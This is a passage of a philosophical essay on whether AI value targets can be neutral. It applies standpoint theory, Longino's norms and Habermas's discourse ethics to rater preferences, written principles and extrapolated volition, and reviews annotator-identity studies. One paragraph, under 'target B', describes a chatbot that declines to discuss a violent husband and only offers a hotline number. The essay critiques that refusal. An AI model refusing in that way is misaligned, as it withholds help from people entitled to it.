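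Harding rejects the idea that defenders of neutrality could accept her advice and keep the old ideal, treating marginalised lives as a better route to value-free results. She says this would suggest that ideas can escape their place in history and that only false beliefs have social causes. She also finds it odd to rely on political values while doing research and then treat them as contamination in the findings.

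These are good replies to someone who wants a value-free target, but they don't count against impartiality in aim, the attempt to avoid advancing any one contested outlook. Harding wants research to eliminate loyalty to femininity as well as to masculinity, which sounds a lot like impartiality between the two. Gabriel could adopt most of her programme and still look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse.

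### Five steps for examining a value target

Harding was writing about research, but a developer could turn her programme into five questions:

1. Who chose the value target?
2. What do the people who chose it all take for granted?
3. Who suffers when the system gets things wrong?
4. What do those people report?
5. What should the developer revise?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband hits her when he is angry, and asks how she can keep him calm.

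Under target A, the developer hired the raters, wrote their instructions and decided to average their scores. The raters only picked between answers. Suppose nearly all of them prefer the answer that tells the woman to leave tonight and call the police. They may all be assuming that the police will help and that she has somewhere to go, so their agreement doesn't show that the advice is safe. If they are wrong, she bears the consequences. So the developer asks women who have been in her situation. Several say that their right to stay in the country depended on their husbands. Others say that the violence got worse when they tried to leave. The developer now has reason to instruct the raters to prefer answers that begin by finding out what the woman can safely do. The original raters could accept this change without changing their values, because they wanted her to be safe.

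Under target B, the developer's staff wrote that the model must be harmless. They may all have assumed that refusing to answer does no harm. If so, when a woman asks about living with a violent man, the model declines to discuss it and gives her a telephone number. Women who got this reply might report that they couldn't make a call with the man in the next room. The staff should then rewrite the principle to count the harm done by refusing. Strong reflexivity also requires the company to ask why nobody there had thought of a refusal as harmful. Fear of bad publicity is a likely reason.

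Target C, coherent extrapolated volition, is harder to examine because nobody has built it, so nobody has suffered from its mistakes or can report on them. The second question is still informative. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, borrows the philosopher Briana Toole's example of Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair in a building full of stairs and heavy doors. Milanovich imagines that Elsabeth is ashamed of her body, and that after working through this with others she comes to see the shame as something her society forced on her, and may take pride in her body instead.

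Yudkowsky's procedure relies on what we would want if we were the people we wish we were. Elsabeth might wish to be someone who walks if she is ashamed, or wish for better buildings if she is proud. Yudkowsky could answer that his imagined people grow up together and would have had these conversations. But then her wishes would depend on the company she is imagined to keep, which the designer has to choose.

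The five steps therefore rank some value targets. They rank target A with the new instructions above target A with the old ones, and the revised principle in target B above the original. Between A and B, the one that exposes its assumptions more fully to the people affected ranks higher. That will often be B, because people can read and dispute a written principle, while the raters' assumption was spread over thousands of choices and nobody stated it. A company loses this advantage if it writes its principles in private. The steps are a reason not to rely on C now, but they don't show that its ideal is mistaken.

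The answers to the first four questions do not always determine the answer to the fifth. Suppose the women whom the developer consulted disagree. Some stayed too long and want the chatbot to press her to leave. Others say that an adviser who presses a frightened woman is one more person giving her orders. Both groups know the facts, and neither is hiding an assumption.

The third question has its own difficulty, because a developer can't tell who suffers from the system's errors without some idea of what an error is. If the woman leaves, her husband may be miserable and blame the chatbot for breaking up his marriage. Nearly everyone would say his complaint should carry little weight. That is a moral judgment the developer brought to the inquiry rather than learned from it.

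### Who decides who is marginalised?

Harding would say that the husband belongs to a dominant group, so his complaint is a poor place to begin. The husband might reply that nobody listens to men like him. JD Vance describes the makers of AI as extremely secular and progressive, which would make religious conservatives marginal in their laboratories. A developer who wants to start from marginalised lives needs a theory of society to identify them, which invites the objection that the programme is circular. A theory from a dominant standpoint may pick the wrong people, while using one from a marginalised standpoint means somebody has already decided whom to trust. Cormick raised much the same objection to Ashton.

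Harding concedes in a note that people who look for the best starting points are not outside history themselves, and says this is why reflexivity is so important. But reflexivity also needs a marginalised perspective, so the same problem recurs. A reviewer asked Milanovich who recognises distorted beliefs among the oppressed, and why that recognition isn't distorted too. Milanovich replies that recognising oppression is a social activity and that nobody does it from an undistorted position. This is probably true, but a developer still has to decide whose recognition to rely on.

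This kind of circularity does little damage if the results can correct the starting point, as they sometimes do. Harding writes that women's lives are worse than their brothers' in "so many cases", but adds that this isn't true in every case, because African-American and Latina writers had pointed out that poor men in their communities were often no better off than their sisters. Feminists had started by sorting people by sex, and some of those people told them this was too crude. But a group left out of the initial sorting may never get the chance to object.

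In the model of raters' scores, if one group shares a bias *s*₁ and another shares a bias *s*₂, the gap between their average scores is *s*₁ − *s*₂. If there is a gap, the developer can infer that at least one group is biased, but not which. To find out which, she needs evidence about what happens to women who leave. So her first list of marginalised groups can contain mistakes, as long as it includes people who don't share the raters' assumptions.

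The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's version of standpoint epistemology needs almost no theory of society. His blog post *Empiricism is a Standpoint Epistemology* (2018) starts from the ordinary idea that people with more experience of something will, other things being equal, know more about it, provided they think about it. The developer then only needs to find out who has had the relevant experience, which people disagree about much less than they do about who is oppressed.

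But plenty of people who aren't oppressed have relevant experience. A devout conservative may know better than the developers how a chatbot talks to someone who thinks divorce is a sin. If the aim is to find hidden assumptions, she should be asked too. Used this way, the programme isn't specifically left-wing, and it loses much of its appeal to critics who wanted it to favour the oppressed.

### One working class, many margins

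The original argument, which the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács published in 1923, depended heavily on its theory of society. He argued that under capitalism almost everything becomes a commodity, including the worker's labour. A worker who realises that he is himself for sale has understood the principle on which the whole society runs, while his employer can prosper without understanding it. The worker's advantage comes from his place at the centre of production, not simply from suffering.

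Bat-Ami Bar On objected in 1993 that this argument works only if society has a single centre. If class, sex and race each organise society separately, several groups are marginal, each to a different centre, and Lukács gives no reason to think one of them understands society better than the rest. If they all have the same advantage, that advantage can't settle disputes between them. Susan Hekman added in 1997 that once standpoint theorists accept many standpoints, they need some other ground for preferring one account to another.

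Feminists have tried to extend the argument. Nancy Hartsock gave women's unpaid housework the role that wage labour had for Marx, though she later put more weight on the variety of women's experience. In AI, Lukács's argument fits the raters surprisingly well, because they sell their judgments and the developer presents the result as what people prefer. A rater who has learned to click whatever the guidelines reward knows something about target A that the company's customers do not. The argument fits the woman with the violent husband much less, because her knowledge comes from what has happened to her. Bright's ordinary empiricism is enough to explain why a developer should ask her.

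Harding says that thought has to start from many conflicting lives rather than a single centre, and that each can make the resulting accounts less partial. She admits that this sounds impossible, but says that mothers, domestic workers and professional negotiators do it every day. This is a good answer for research, because a sociologist can study both the immigrant wife's visa problem and the religious wife's fear of divorce. But the developer has to decide what the chatbot will say, and two instructions, unlike two research questions, can contradict each other.

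### Counting votes or achieving a standpoint

Bright has since drawn on W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights leader, to propose a way to handle such conflicts. *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024) argues that, under conditions often found in real oppression, the majority view of the marginalised deserves deference on questions that matter to them. As Milanovich reports Bright's position, the group's standpoint is whatever would win a hypothetical vote among its affected members. A leader should represent that view much as a good union official does, even if she thinks it is wrong.

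Part of his case rests on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, where *n* is odd. Each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

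where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. People who are individually only a little better than a coin toss can be very reliable together.

Bright's proposal leaves out the achievement thesis, which says that a group reaches a standpoint only through reflection and struggle. He suspects that this thesis lets an educated few decide in advance what the oppressed really think. Achieving a standpoint then means, in a line that Milanovich quotes, coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Du Bois used the term "car window sociology" for judging people one has barely met.

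According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a related worry. He argues that when universities and activist groups defer to marginalised people, they mostly give power to the elite members of marginalised groups. A company that consults two professors and a charity director may have this problem, even if all three belong to the relevant marginalised group.

Milanovich raises two objections to Bright. The first is that oppressed people, like everyone else, absorb false and harmful beliefs. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes a woman in rural India who has come to think, after talking to people around her, that it is natural for her husband to beat her. If most women in her position agree with her, Bright's leader has to represent that view. Condorcet's theorem makes the problem worse, because if *p* is 0.4 instead of 0.6, a majority of 101 people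 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also requires people to form their opinions independently, and women who have all heard the same thing from the same elders don't.

The second objection is that a survey records what people believe but not how they came to believe it, so their beliefs can look more fixed to a leader than they are. Milanovich illustrates what is missing with Elsabeth, who learned without struggle where the building lacks automatic doors, because she goes through it every day. To achieve a standpoint, she would have to work out with others who else the building doesn't work for. She might discover that many trans students also need a safe bathroom, and campaign with them.

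Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares this process to the training that makes someone an expert. She concludes that being marginalised is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows why Bright is worried, since experts usually decide who counts as an expert.

Milanovich answers Bright's charge of dogmatism by saying that people can always revise a standpoint. An analysis that doesn't fit the experience of the group's members has failed as a description, so it can't be a good criticism either. If activists kept to this, little of Bright's complaint would remain. But somebody has to run the revisions. Milanovich says that what counts as an achievement will largely depend on a community's own standards of deliberation, and people with more education and free time tend to dominate deliberations.

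Milanovich is right that a majority of the oppressed can be wrong, though as Bright says, nobody should assume that it is wrong. A developer can respect both points by surveying the people affected, publishing what they say, and then letting organised groups dispute it. A group that rejects the majority view would have to say which belief is mistaken and how it knows. In Srinivasan's example a group could do this, because wife-beating is much rarer in some places, which is evidence that it isn't natural.

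Such evidence won't settle whether a chatbot should press a woman to leave. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct, so unless there is a moral fact for the women to find, *p* has no meaning and the vote shows only what most of them want. That may be an excellent reason to follow the vote, but on grounds of fairness rather than because the women know better.

### Longino's alternative

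Helen Longino, whose four norms for a scientific community came up in connection with the bias paradox, agrees with Harding that people's background beliefs affect what they take the evidence to show. She also agrees that the person most likely to notice such a belief is someone who doesn't share it. But she leaves out the epistemic advantage thesis, so a developer who follows her norms doesn't need to know who is oppressed or whether anyone has achieved a standpoint.

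Longino asks for public venues for criticism, and target A, as developers usually run it, has none. Raters work alone, with no place to say that both answers are bad or that the question is wrong. Developers then average the ratings, so a dissenter is outvoted and nobody answers her objection. Target B could do well if the company published its principles, invited objections and explained which ones it had accepted. People can criticise the published design of target C, but they can't argue with the imagined people whose wishes it would follow.

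However, a community could satisfy all four norms without hearing from a single woman who had been beaten. Longino would want her criticism answered if she made it, and Harding tells the developer to go and look for her, so in that respect the two proposals fit together well. Both depend on some contact between the groups. Harding notes that her approach needs some marginal voices to reach the people at the centre, and that it would hardly develop under a totalitarian government. Her approach would also be harder to use in a company that forbade its raters to discuss their work.

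Longino also requires shared standards, which people arguing about values often lack. Scientists who disagree about a drug can usually agree on what a good trial would look like, but the women who disagree about pressing and respecting have no trial to run. Longino leaves this problem open, and discourse ethics is an attempt to solve it by deriving a standard from the discussion itself.

### Where the standard comes from

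Strong objectivity is a method for finding hidden values, but judging those values needs a standard from somewhere else. Harding acknowledges this in *After Mr. Nowhere*, writing that strong objectivity "requires direction by social justice values and interests". *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* summarises Harding's programme as openly political and aiming to set standards for a science that serves social justice movements.

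She does defend these democratic values, on the grounds that research guided by them has turned out to be less distorted. If she is right, even a scientist with no interest in politics has a reason to adopt them. But that reason is about accuracy, so Solomon's caution about testing values by their usefulness to research applies to it. We can't use a record of accurate research to decide whether a frightened woman's safety should come before her own choice.

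How much this matters depends on the critic's audience. A husband who believes wives should obey could go through all five steps, learn exactly what his wife thinks, and not care. But a developer who has promised to benefit everyone must, after hearing from the women her chatbot failed, either change it or explain why those women don't count.

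## Do people in marginalised positions judge AI behaviour better, or only differently?

A developer who follows Harding's advice will ask the people her system has failed, and some of them will disagree with her other raters. Those who disagree may have noticed something the other raters missed. If so, the other raters are mistaken and have a reason to change their ratings, whatever their social position. But the two groups may see the same things and care about them differently, in which case the disagreement supports at most the situated knowledge thesis. The developer would still need a reason to follow one group rather than the other, and if the relativism objection is right, she can't have one.

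### Noticing more and flagging more

A test of the epistemic advantage thesis needs an outside check on whose ratings are correct. If the marginalised group's own ratings were the standard, that group would get a perfect score by definition. An outside check is possible for toxicity, the subject of most research on raters' identity. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Researchers can often find out whether someone left, so they could ask each group of raters to predict this and compare how often each group was right.

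Coded language allows another check. Some antisemites put three pairs of brackets around a name to mark its owner as Jewish, which some raters know and others don't. The test also has to include innocent posts that look similar. Otherwise, as with the mock juries, a group that flagged everything would get the best score. Let *H* be the share of coded posts that a group flags, and *F* the share of innocent ones. Suppose one group has *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.4, while another has *H* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.2. The first group catches more of the coded posts, but *H* − *F* is 0.4 for both. By this measure, the first group is more willing to flag posts but no better at telling coded posts from innocent ones. A group that was better at this would have a higher *H* without a higher *F*.

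Consistency is a weaker check. A rater who calls the same post harmless one day and vicious another probably hasn't understood it, but people who share a prejudice can apply that prejudice very consistently.

All of these checks concern facts. They can't settle whether a joke that drives away one reader in fifty is harmful enough to block.

### Comparing raters by identity

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared amateur raters with feminist and antiracist activists. According to Goyal and colleagues, the amateurs were more likely to mislabel posts as racist or sexist. But this is evidence of better judgement only if the activists' own labels were right. Goyal and colleagues also mention a study in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones, so using expert raters does not guarantee an unbiased result.

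Goyal and colleagues recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither. All three rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups. Goyal and colleagues found that a rater's identity made a statistically significant difference to ratings of the comments that mentioned the groups. Such a difference need not be large, and it doesn't show which pool was right. Raters also had to score at least 75 per cent on screening questions about toxicity, which may have narrowed the differences by excluding people with unusual views. The study tested only whether ratings differed, so Goyal and colleagues go beyond it when they suggest letting the people most likely to be targeted "determine the ground truth".

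Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans from a range of age and ethnic groups rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with the usual three to five. They then measured how much members of each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latino raters agreed most by one measure and white raters by two others, so even this type of consistency doesn't identify one group as the best judges. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately avoid calling differences in ratings "bias". Safety experts also labelled every conversation, but comparing each group's ratings with theirs would mainly show which group thinks most like safety experts.

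The most informative comparison is a more recent one, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts for harm. The posts were about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and each was rated by three members of the group it concerned and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, more often because outsiders saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ people. In posts about Asian people, members more often saw harm where outsiders saw none.

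This pattern doesn't fit the complaint that marginalised people are oversensitive, since for most of the groups, outsiders flagged more than members did. One explanation is that members recognise jokes and reclaimed insults. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop where participants described similar cases, in which raters unfamiliar with queer culture labelled drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful but passed equivalent heterosexual content. These reports come from four people and don't show how common such errors are. But they describe factual mistakes about what the speakers were doing, and a filter trained on such mistakes would remove health advice that people need.

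Some of the 27.5 per cent must be due to chance, though, because each panel had only three raters. Suppose every rater, member or outsider, has a 0.8 probability of calling a certain post toxic. A majority of three will then call it toxic with probability 0.896, and two such panels will disagree about 19 per cent of the time (2 × 0.896 × 0.104). Chance can't explain all of the disagreement, since Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two sets of ratings.

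Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as the gold standard, so they assume that members judge better instead of testing it. They trained a model on those ratings and found that it predicted them about 5.5 per cent better than OpenAI's o4-mini did, but a model trained on the outsiders' ratings would presumably have predicted those well too. Their assumption is still reasonable, because they asked raters whether a post would be toxic to the group it concerned, and members belong to that group. A fairer test would ask members and outsiders to predict how a second, much larger panel of members would react.

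### What else explains the differences?

Identity only partly explains raters' judgements. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. A developer who recruits raters by race alone would miss the effect of these beliefs, because people of the same race can hold very different beliefs about racism.

Experience matters too. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of harm ratings for AI, the strongest predictors of a high rating were having met toxicity online and using social media often. These people may have learned to recognise harm through experience, or people who easily see harm may remember more of what they met online as toxic. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes*, however, cites earlier research in which liberals perceived more harm in hate speech, so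 politics may not have the same effect everywhere.

Women gave higher harm ratings than men in *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images. To test whether this was because women notice when an image demeans women, the researchers repeated the comparison without the images that depicted women. They concluded that those images did not drive the women's higher ratings. If the women knew something the men didn't, it was therefore not mainly about how the images depicted women.

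Which explanation people prefer is a poor guide to who knows more. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared explanations of ableist language written from lived experience with explanations written by an AI. The human explanations gave more cultural insight, but the AI's were clearer, and participants strongly preferred the AI's. This matters for target A because raters may reward clarity over knowledge.

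### An identity is not a standpoint

Most of these studies sort raters by demographic group, but according to the achievement thesis, people reach a standpoint only through reflection and struggle. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) therefore warn developers not to assume that recruiting a few people from a marginalised group captures its standpoint. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have thought together about how the group is treated.

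Their main concern is what they call perspectival homogenization, which happens when some step in building an AI system excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. A developer can cause it by hiring raters who are all alike, or later by the way she combines raters' answers. Suppose one rater in five recognises a coded insult and the others take it for an innocent remark. By the formula behind Condorcet's theorem, the probability that a majority of randomly picked raters will recognise it is about 0.10 with three raters and about 0.06 with five.

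The same vote would rightly overrule the minority if they had misread an innocent remark. So the developer has to tell the two cases apart, and Fazelpour and Fleisher's best suggestion is to ask raters for their reasons. If a rater can say where a phrase comes from and who uses it, the others can check her explanation. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that this applies just as much to questions with a correct answer. One evaluator may see that a chatbot's answer would expose someone's identity because she knows of another dataset that could be combined with it, and if the developer averaged the ratings, her warning would be treated as noise.

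This is a good argument for preserving disagreement, but it doesn't show that marginalised raters are more often right. Fazelpour and Fleisher use standpoint theory, which they endorse, as a premise, and in their hate speech example they assume that the outvoted minority is best placed to identify harm. They acknowledge that weaker premises, such as Bright's empiricism, would support a similar argument. Their advice to work with leaders and advocates is also open to Táíwò's worry that consultation mostly gives power to a group's elite.

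### Raters who explain where they stand

If people reach a standpoint through reflection, researchers could ask raters to reflect and see what changes. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues tried this in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) with 30 crowd workers, five of whom also gave hour-long interviews. They wanted to know which parts of a rater's background mattered to a particular judgment, whereas datasets such as DICES and PRISM record that background only once.

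The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, then noted how each had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in relationships. Finally, they rated the fairness of two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products. They marked the passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to parts of their identity and explained the connection. The whole task took them 32 minutes on average.

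Their explanations show that a fixed label captures a person's perspective poorly. One Black woman drew on her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she criticised the skincare one. Others reasoned about people unlike themselves. One man had never faced discrimination in hiring but could imagine how upset it would make him. The skincare advertisement promised readers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A Black woman who disliked her own skin said this made her feel good, while a white woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Both reports may be accurate, and neither reader had missed anything the other could point out.

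One worker, who had rated the job advertisement "very fair", corrected herself when she noticed on reflection that asking for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Almost anyone would call this an improvement, because she found a consequence she had overlooked. Several workers also became more aware of what they didn't know, and one admitted that she tends to overlook the needs of disabled people.

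The task was emotionally difficult for some workers. One man found it painful to remember his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another worried about who would see her data. Some workers seem to have protected themselves by writing very little, such as one man whose whole explanation was "Women". A developer who relies on marginalised raters asks them to do this difficult work for her. *Queering the Audits* adds that queer raters who moderate content spend their working days reading hatred aimed at people like them.

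Arzberger and colleagues say that such reflection strengthens objectivity in Harding's sense, by opening people's assumptions to scrutiny. But the workers scrutinised only themselves, and Harding would also want someone to examine the developers who wrote the task. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, and the five people interviewed had volunteered. The researchers had no comparison group, so the woman who changed her mind might have done so just from rereading the advertisement. They had also filled both texts with cues about fairness and told the workers that identity was the topic. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reflection may have been performed.

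### Does reflection improve ratings?

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) ran a larger study with a comparison group in *Activating the Annotator*. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of them because they had relevant experience, such as migrants who rated posts about immigration. Before rating ten posts each, 60 people talked briefly with an AI interviewer about their lives and received a written summary to consult as they worked. The other 44 rated the posts without the interview or summary.

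Recruiting people for their experience made no detectable difference to how harmful they rated the posts (*p* = .61). A study of this size could easily miss a difference of less than about half a standard deviation, but the researchers had written the posts so that experience would matter, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The conversation, however, raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, with an effect size of *r* = .25. This means that a randomly chosen person who had the conversation would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 62 times in 100.

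This fits the idea that belonging to a group isn't enough without reflection. But five exchanges with a chatbot are very different from political struggle, and the effect was, if anything, larger among people recruited because they lacked the relevant experience. Many of them drew on other parts of their background, such as their class or where they grew up.

It is also unclear whether the higher ratings were more accurate. Every post borrowed its framing from hostile groups while avoiding slurs, so a higher rating might mean that the rater had recognised the coded hostility. But there were no innocent posts for comparison, so *F* is unknown. People who have just talked about hardship might be readier to see harm, or might guess that the researchers want them to see it.

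Munir and colleagues reply that the raters didn't converge on one answer. They measured the spread of each post's ratings by entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of raters who chose point *k* on the scale. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and about 2.32 when the ratings are spread evenly over all five points. Average entropy rose from 1.88 without the conversation to 2.05 with it. For posts about gender, the average harm rating barely changed, but the spread grew more than for any other topic.

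This is good evidence that people's lives affect their judgments in different ways. If there is a truth about harm, some raters must have moved away from it when they reflected, so reflection alone can't be relied on to lead raters to it. Munir and colleagues regard the different readings as legitimate and want to record them all, but a developer still has to decide what her chatbot will say. The raters saw one another's reasons only after they had finished rating, so we can't tell from this study whether arguing about those reasons would have changed anyone's mind.

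## Do the rules of free and equal discussion give critics a standard?

If a developer let her raters argue with one another before they gave their scores, they would need rules, at least about who may speak and whether anyone may shout the others down. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas thought that anyone who argues in earnest has already accepted such rules. Their theory, discourse ethics, tries to build a moral standard on this idea. If it succeeds, critics of AI neutrality have a standard that no developer can reject while still arguing in earnest.

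### What arguing commits people to

Habermas accused Foucault of performative contradiction for offering reasons while treating reason as a kind of power. Discourse ethics uses the same idea to identify the rules of argument. If people can't deny a rule without relying on it, the rule is part of arguing itself.

In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Apel gives examples of speakers who contradict themselves. Someone who asserts that she doesn't exist contradicts herself. So does someone who says a statement is true but adds that nobody could ever be expected to agree with it, since calling it true suggests that other people have reason to agree. Apel thinks a person also contradicts herself if she asserts that she needn't treat everyone who might join the argument as having equal rights. He also describes a speaker who tries harder and harder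 to persuade an audience that nobody can set aside their own peculiarities, while evidently hoping that his listeners will set theirs aside and be persuaded.

Critics of AI neutrality can hold claim 2, that every value target reflects the standpoint of those who chose it, without being in that speaker's position, even though he sounds like one of them. A standpoint can influence what people believe without stopping them from following an argument.

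Habermas borrowed his list of rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets them out, they amount to this:

1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express attitudes, wishes and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from doing these things.

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, adds that participants must mean what they say. He knows that people break these rules all the time, but argues that they can't break them openly and still claim to have settled something by argument. His 1983 essay on discourse ethics gives the example of a group that reports having silenced certain people and then convinced itself that a norm was justified. The report sounds wrong because a group that has silenced its opponents hasn't found out whether they were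 right.

Apel and Habermas disagreed about how much this proves. Apel wanted an "ultimate" justification, so he had to answer the old puzzle that any proof of a first principle seems to need a further proof, go round in a circle, or stop at a dogma. He replied that the puzzle arises only when people try to derive one statement from others. He thought nobody needs to derive the rules of argument, because anyone who demands a proof of them is already arguing and so relies on them. He took this circularity as a sign that the rules are unavoidable.

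Habermas was more cautious. He thought the test of contradiction identifies the rules but doesn't justify them. This seems right, since an assumption can be unavoidable and still be false. Siegel's argument against relativism had the same limit.

### From the rules to a moral principle

These rules cover how to discuss a value target, but a developer also needs to know which target to choose. Habermas connects discussion to choice with two principles about norms, which are rules of conduct presented as binding on everyone they apply to.

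Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion that aims at agreement through reasons. The universalisation principle, (U), specifies what they would have to accept. In its later version, a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the effects that its general observance can be expected to have on each person's interests and values.

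(U) is more demanding than it looks, because each person a norm affects has to be able to accept what it does to everyone affected, not just to themselves. For *n* people, that makes *n*² judgments instead of *n*. A rule about a mother, a father and their son requires nine. The mother has to be able to accept what the rule does to her, to the father and to their son, and the father and son each have to make the same three judgments.

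Habermas's 1998 derivation of (U) runs roughly as follows:

1. People who disagree about norms want to settle the matter by argument, without violence or mere compromise.
2. They no longer share a religion or an idea of the good life, so all they have in common is the practice of arguing.
3. If that practice is their only resource, a norm is justified only if all concerned could accept it in argument, which is (D).
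4. People who argue assume that nobody with something relevant to say is missing, that all have an equal chance to speak, that everyone is sincere and that nobody is under pressure.
5. If everyone has an equal say, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can influence the outcome.
6. If nobody lies or threatens, nothing except reasons can influence it.
7. Since the participants are looking for agreement, they must accept the norm together.
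8. So a valid norm is one that satisfies (U).

Line 5 is the weak step because an equal chance to speak lets everyone state their interests but doesn't determine how much weight those interests get. In a village where everybody believes that God's commands matter more than human wishes, the villagers could discuss a norm freely, with equal turns, and all accept it for a reason that gives no weight to anyone's interests, without breaking any rule of argument. Line 5 holds only if people already think that interests matter and that each person's matter equally, which is most of what (U) was supposed to establish.

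Hardly any scholar thinks the derivation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names one possible exception, Habermas's follower William Rehg. *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* (Finlayson, 2000) argues that the derivation is impossible.

Habermas revised the theory several times. In 1983 he wanted to derive (U) from the rules of argument and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then to infer (D) from (U). By 1992 he had reversed the order, starting with (D), which now covered legal as well as moral norms, and keeping (U) for morality alone. Later he called (U) a proposal reached by "abduction", or inference to the best explanation. Heath (2014), in *Rebooting Discourse Ethics*, argues that the revisions undercut Habermas's original defence of (U) because they separate practical discourse from his analysis of what speakers do when they make a claim.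 The revisions also needed stronger premises, and a sceptic could deny each added premise and still take part in argument.

If (U) could be defended in some other way, it would give critics a definite standard. It favours equality and giving reasons over a tradition in which elders or scripture have final authority, so it is not value-free. Such a tradition would also lose influence wherever people applied (U), so (U) is not equal in effect. It is meant to be impartial in aim, because it doesn't assume that any one idea of the good life is correct. Critics can therefore use it without contradicting claim 1, that no value target is free of values.

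### Which targets could everyone accept?

The frightened mother from the earlier example asks a chatbot whether she should read her son's messages in secret. To apply (U) to her question, we ask which rule for the chatbot everyone affected could accept.

(U) excludes both a rule that the chatbot helps any parent who asks and a rule that it never helps, for reasons that parents and teenagers can each understand. A boy whose mother reads everything he writes because she dislikes his girlfriend could hardly accept the first rule. The parents of a child whom a blackmailer is driving towards suicide couldn't accept the second, and most teenagers who thought about this child probably couldn't either.

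It leaves a wide range of rules in between. These rules may differ on how much evidence a parent needs, or whether she must tell her son afterwards, and everybody could perhaps accept several of them. The 1983 version of (U) also required that people prefer a norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. That would narrow the range, quite possibly to nothing, since the mother and son are likely to prefer different rules.

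Target A, the averaged preferences of raters, bypasses the test. Few raters will live with the results, and their scores measure how much they like an answer, whereas the test in (U) is whether someone who suffers from it could accept it. Still, people who had talked it over might agree to use averages for matters where nobody has much to lose, such as how long an answer should be.

People can at least discuss Target B, the developer's written principles, but they risk agreeing only on a word. People who disagree about what counts as harm can all accept that a chatbot should be harmless. Because (U) tests the effects of following a norm, the developer would have to show parents and teenagers how the model responds when it follows the principle. Habermas also separates applying a norm from justifying it. A rule against secret monitoring may be well justified and still be the wrong one to apply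 on a night when a boy has stopped answering his phone.

A developer might instead negotiate her principles with her biggest customers. Apel distinguishes such a deal from an agreement in his sense. In his example, from the essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, rival parties within a mafia settle how to run the drug trade undisturbed. They may bargain quite rationally, but their deal harms people who have no part in the talks. Similarly, a company and a group of schools could agree on a monitoring chatbot that suits them both but harms the pupils.

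Target C, coherent extrapolated volition, looks most like (D), because both depend on what people would agree to under better conditions than the present ones, but they differ about how to find this out. Habermas criticises Kant for supposing that each of us can work out alone what everyone could will. In a real discussion, people may learn that they had misjudged how others see themselves, and may have to redescribe their own interests. An AI that calculated humanity's wishes would also be reasoning alone, however powerful it was. A draft on the forum LessWrong, *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, proposes that sub-agents inside an AI debate one another from different perspectives. But whoever builds the sub-agents decides what each perspective contains, and the draft reports no trial of the idea.

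Habermas can't press this objection very far. No real discussion includes everyone a norm affects, so he lets participants speak for people who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a discussion might then consist of two people imagining everyone else's views, including those of the unborn, and that this is hardly different from one person doing so. For a widely used chatbot, the absent include small children, future users, and people like the boy, whom users ask about without their knowledge, and animals can't take part at all.

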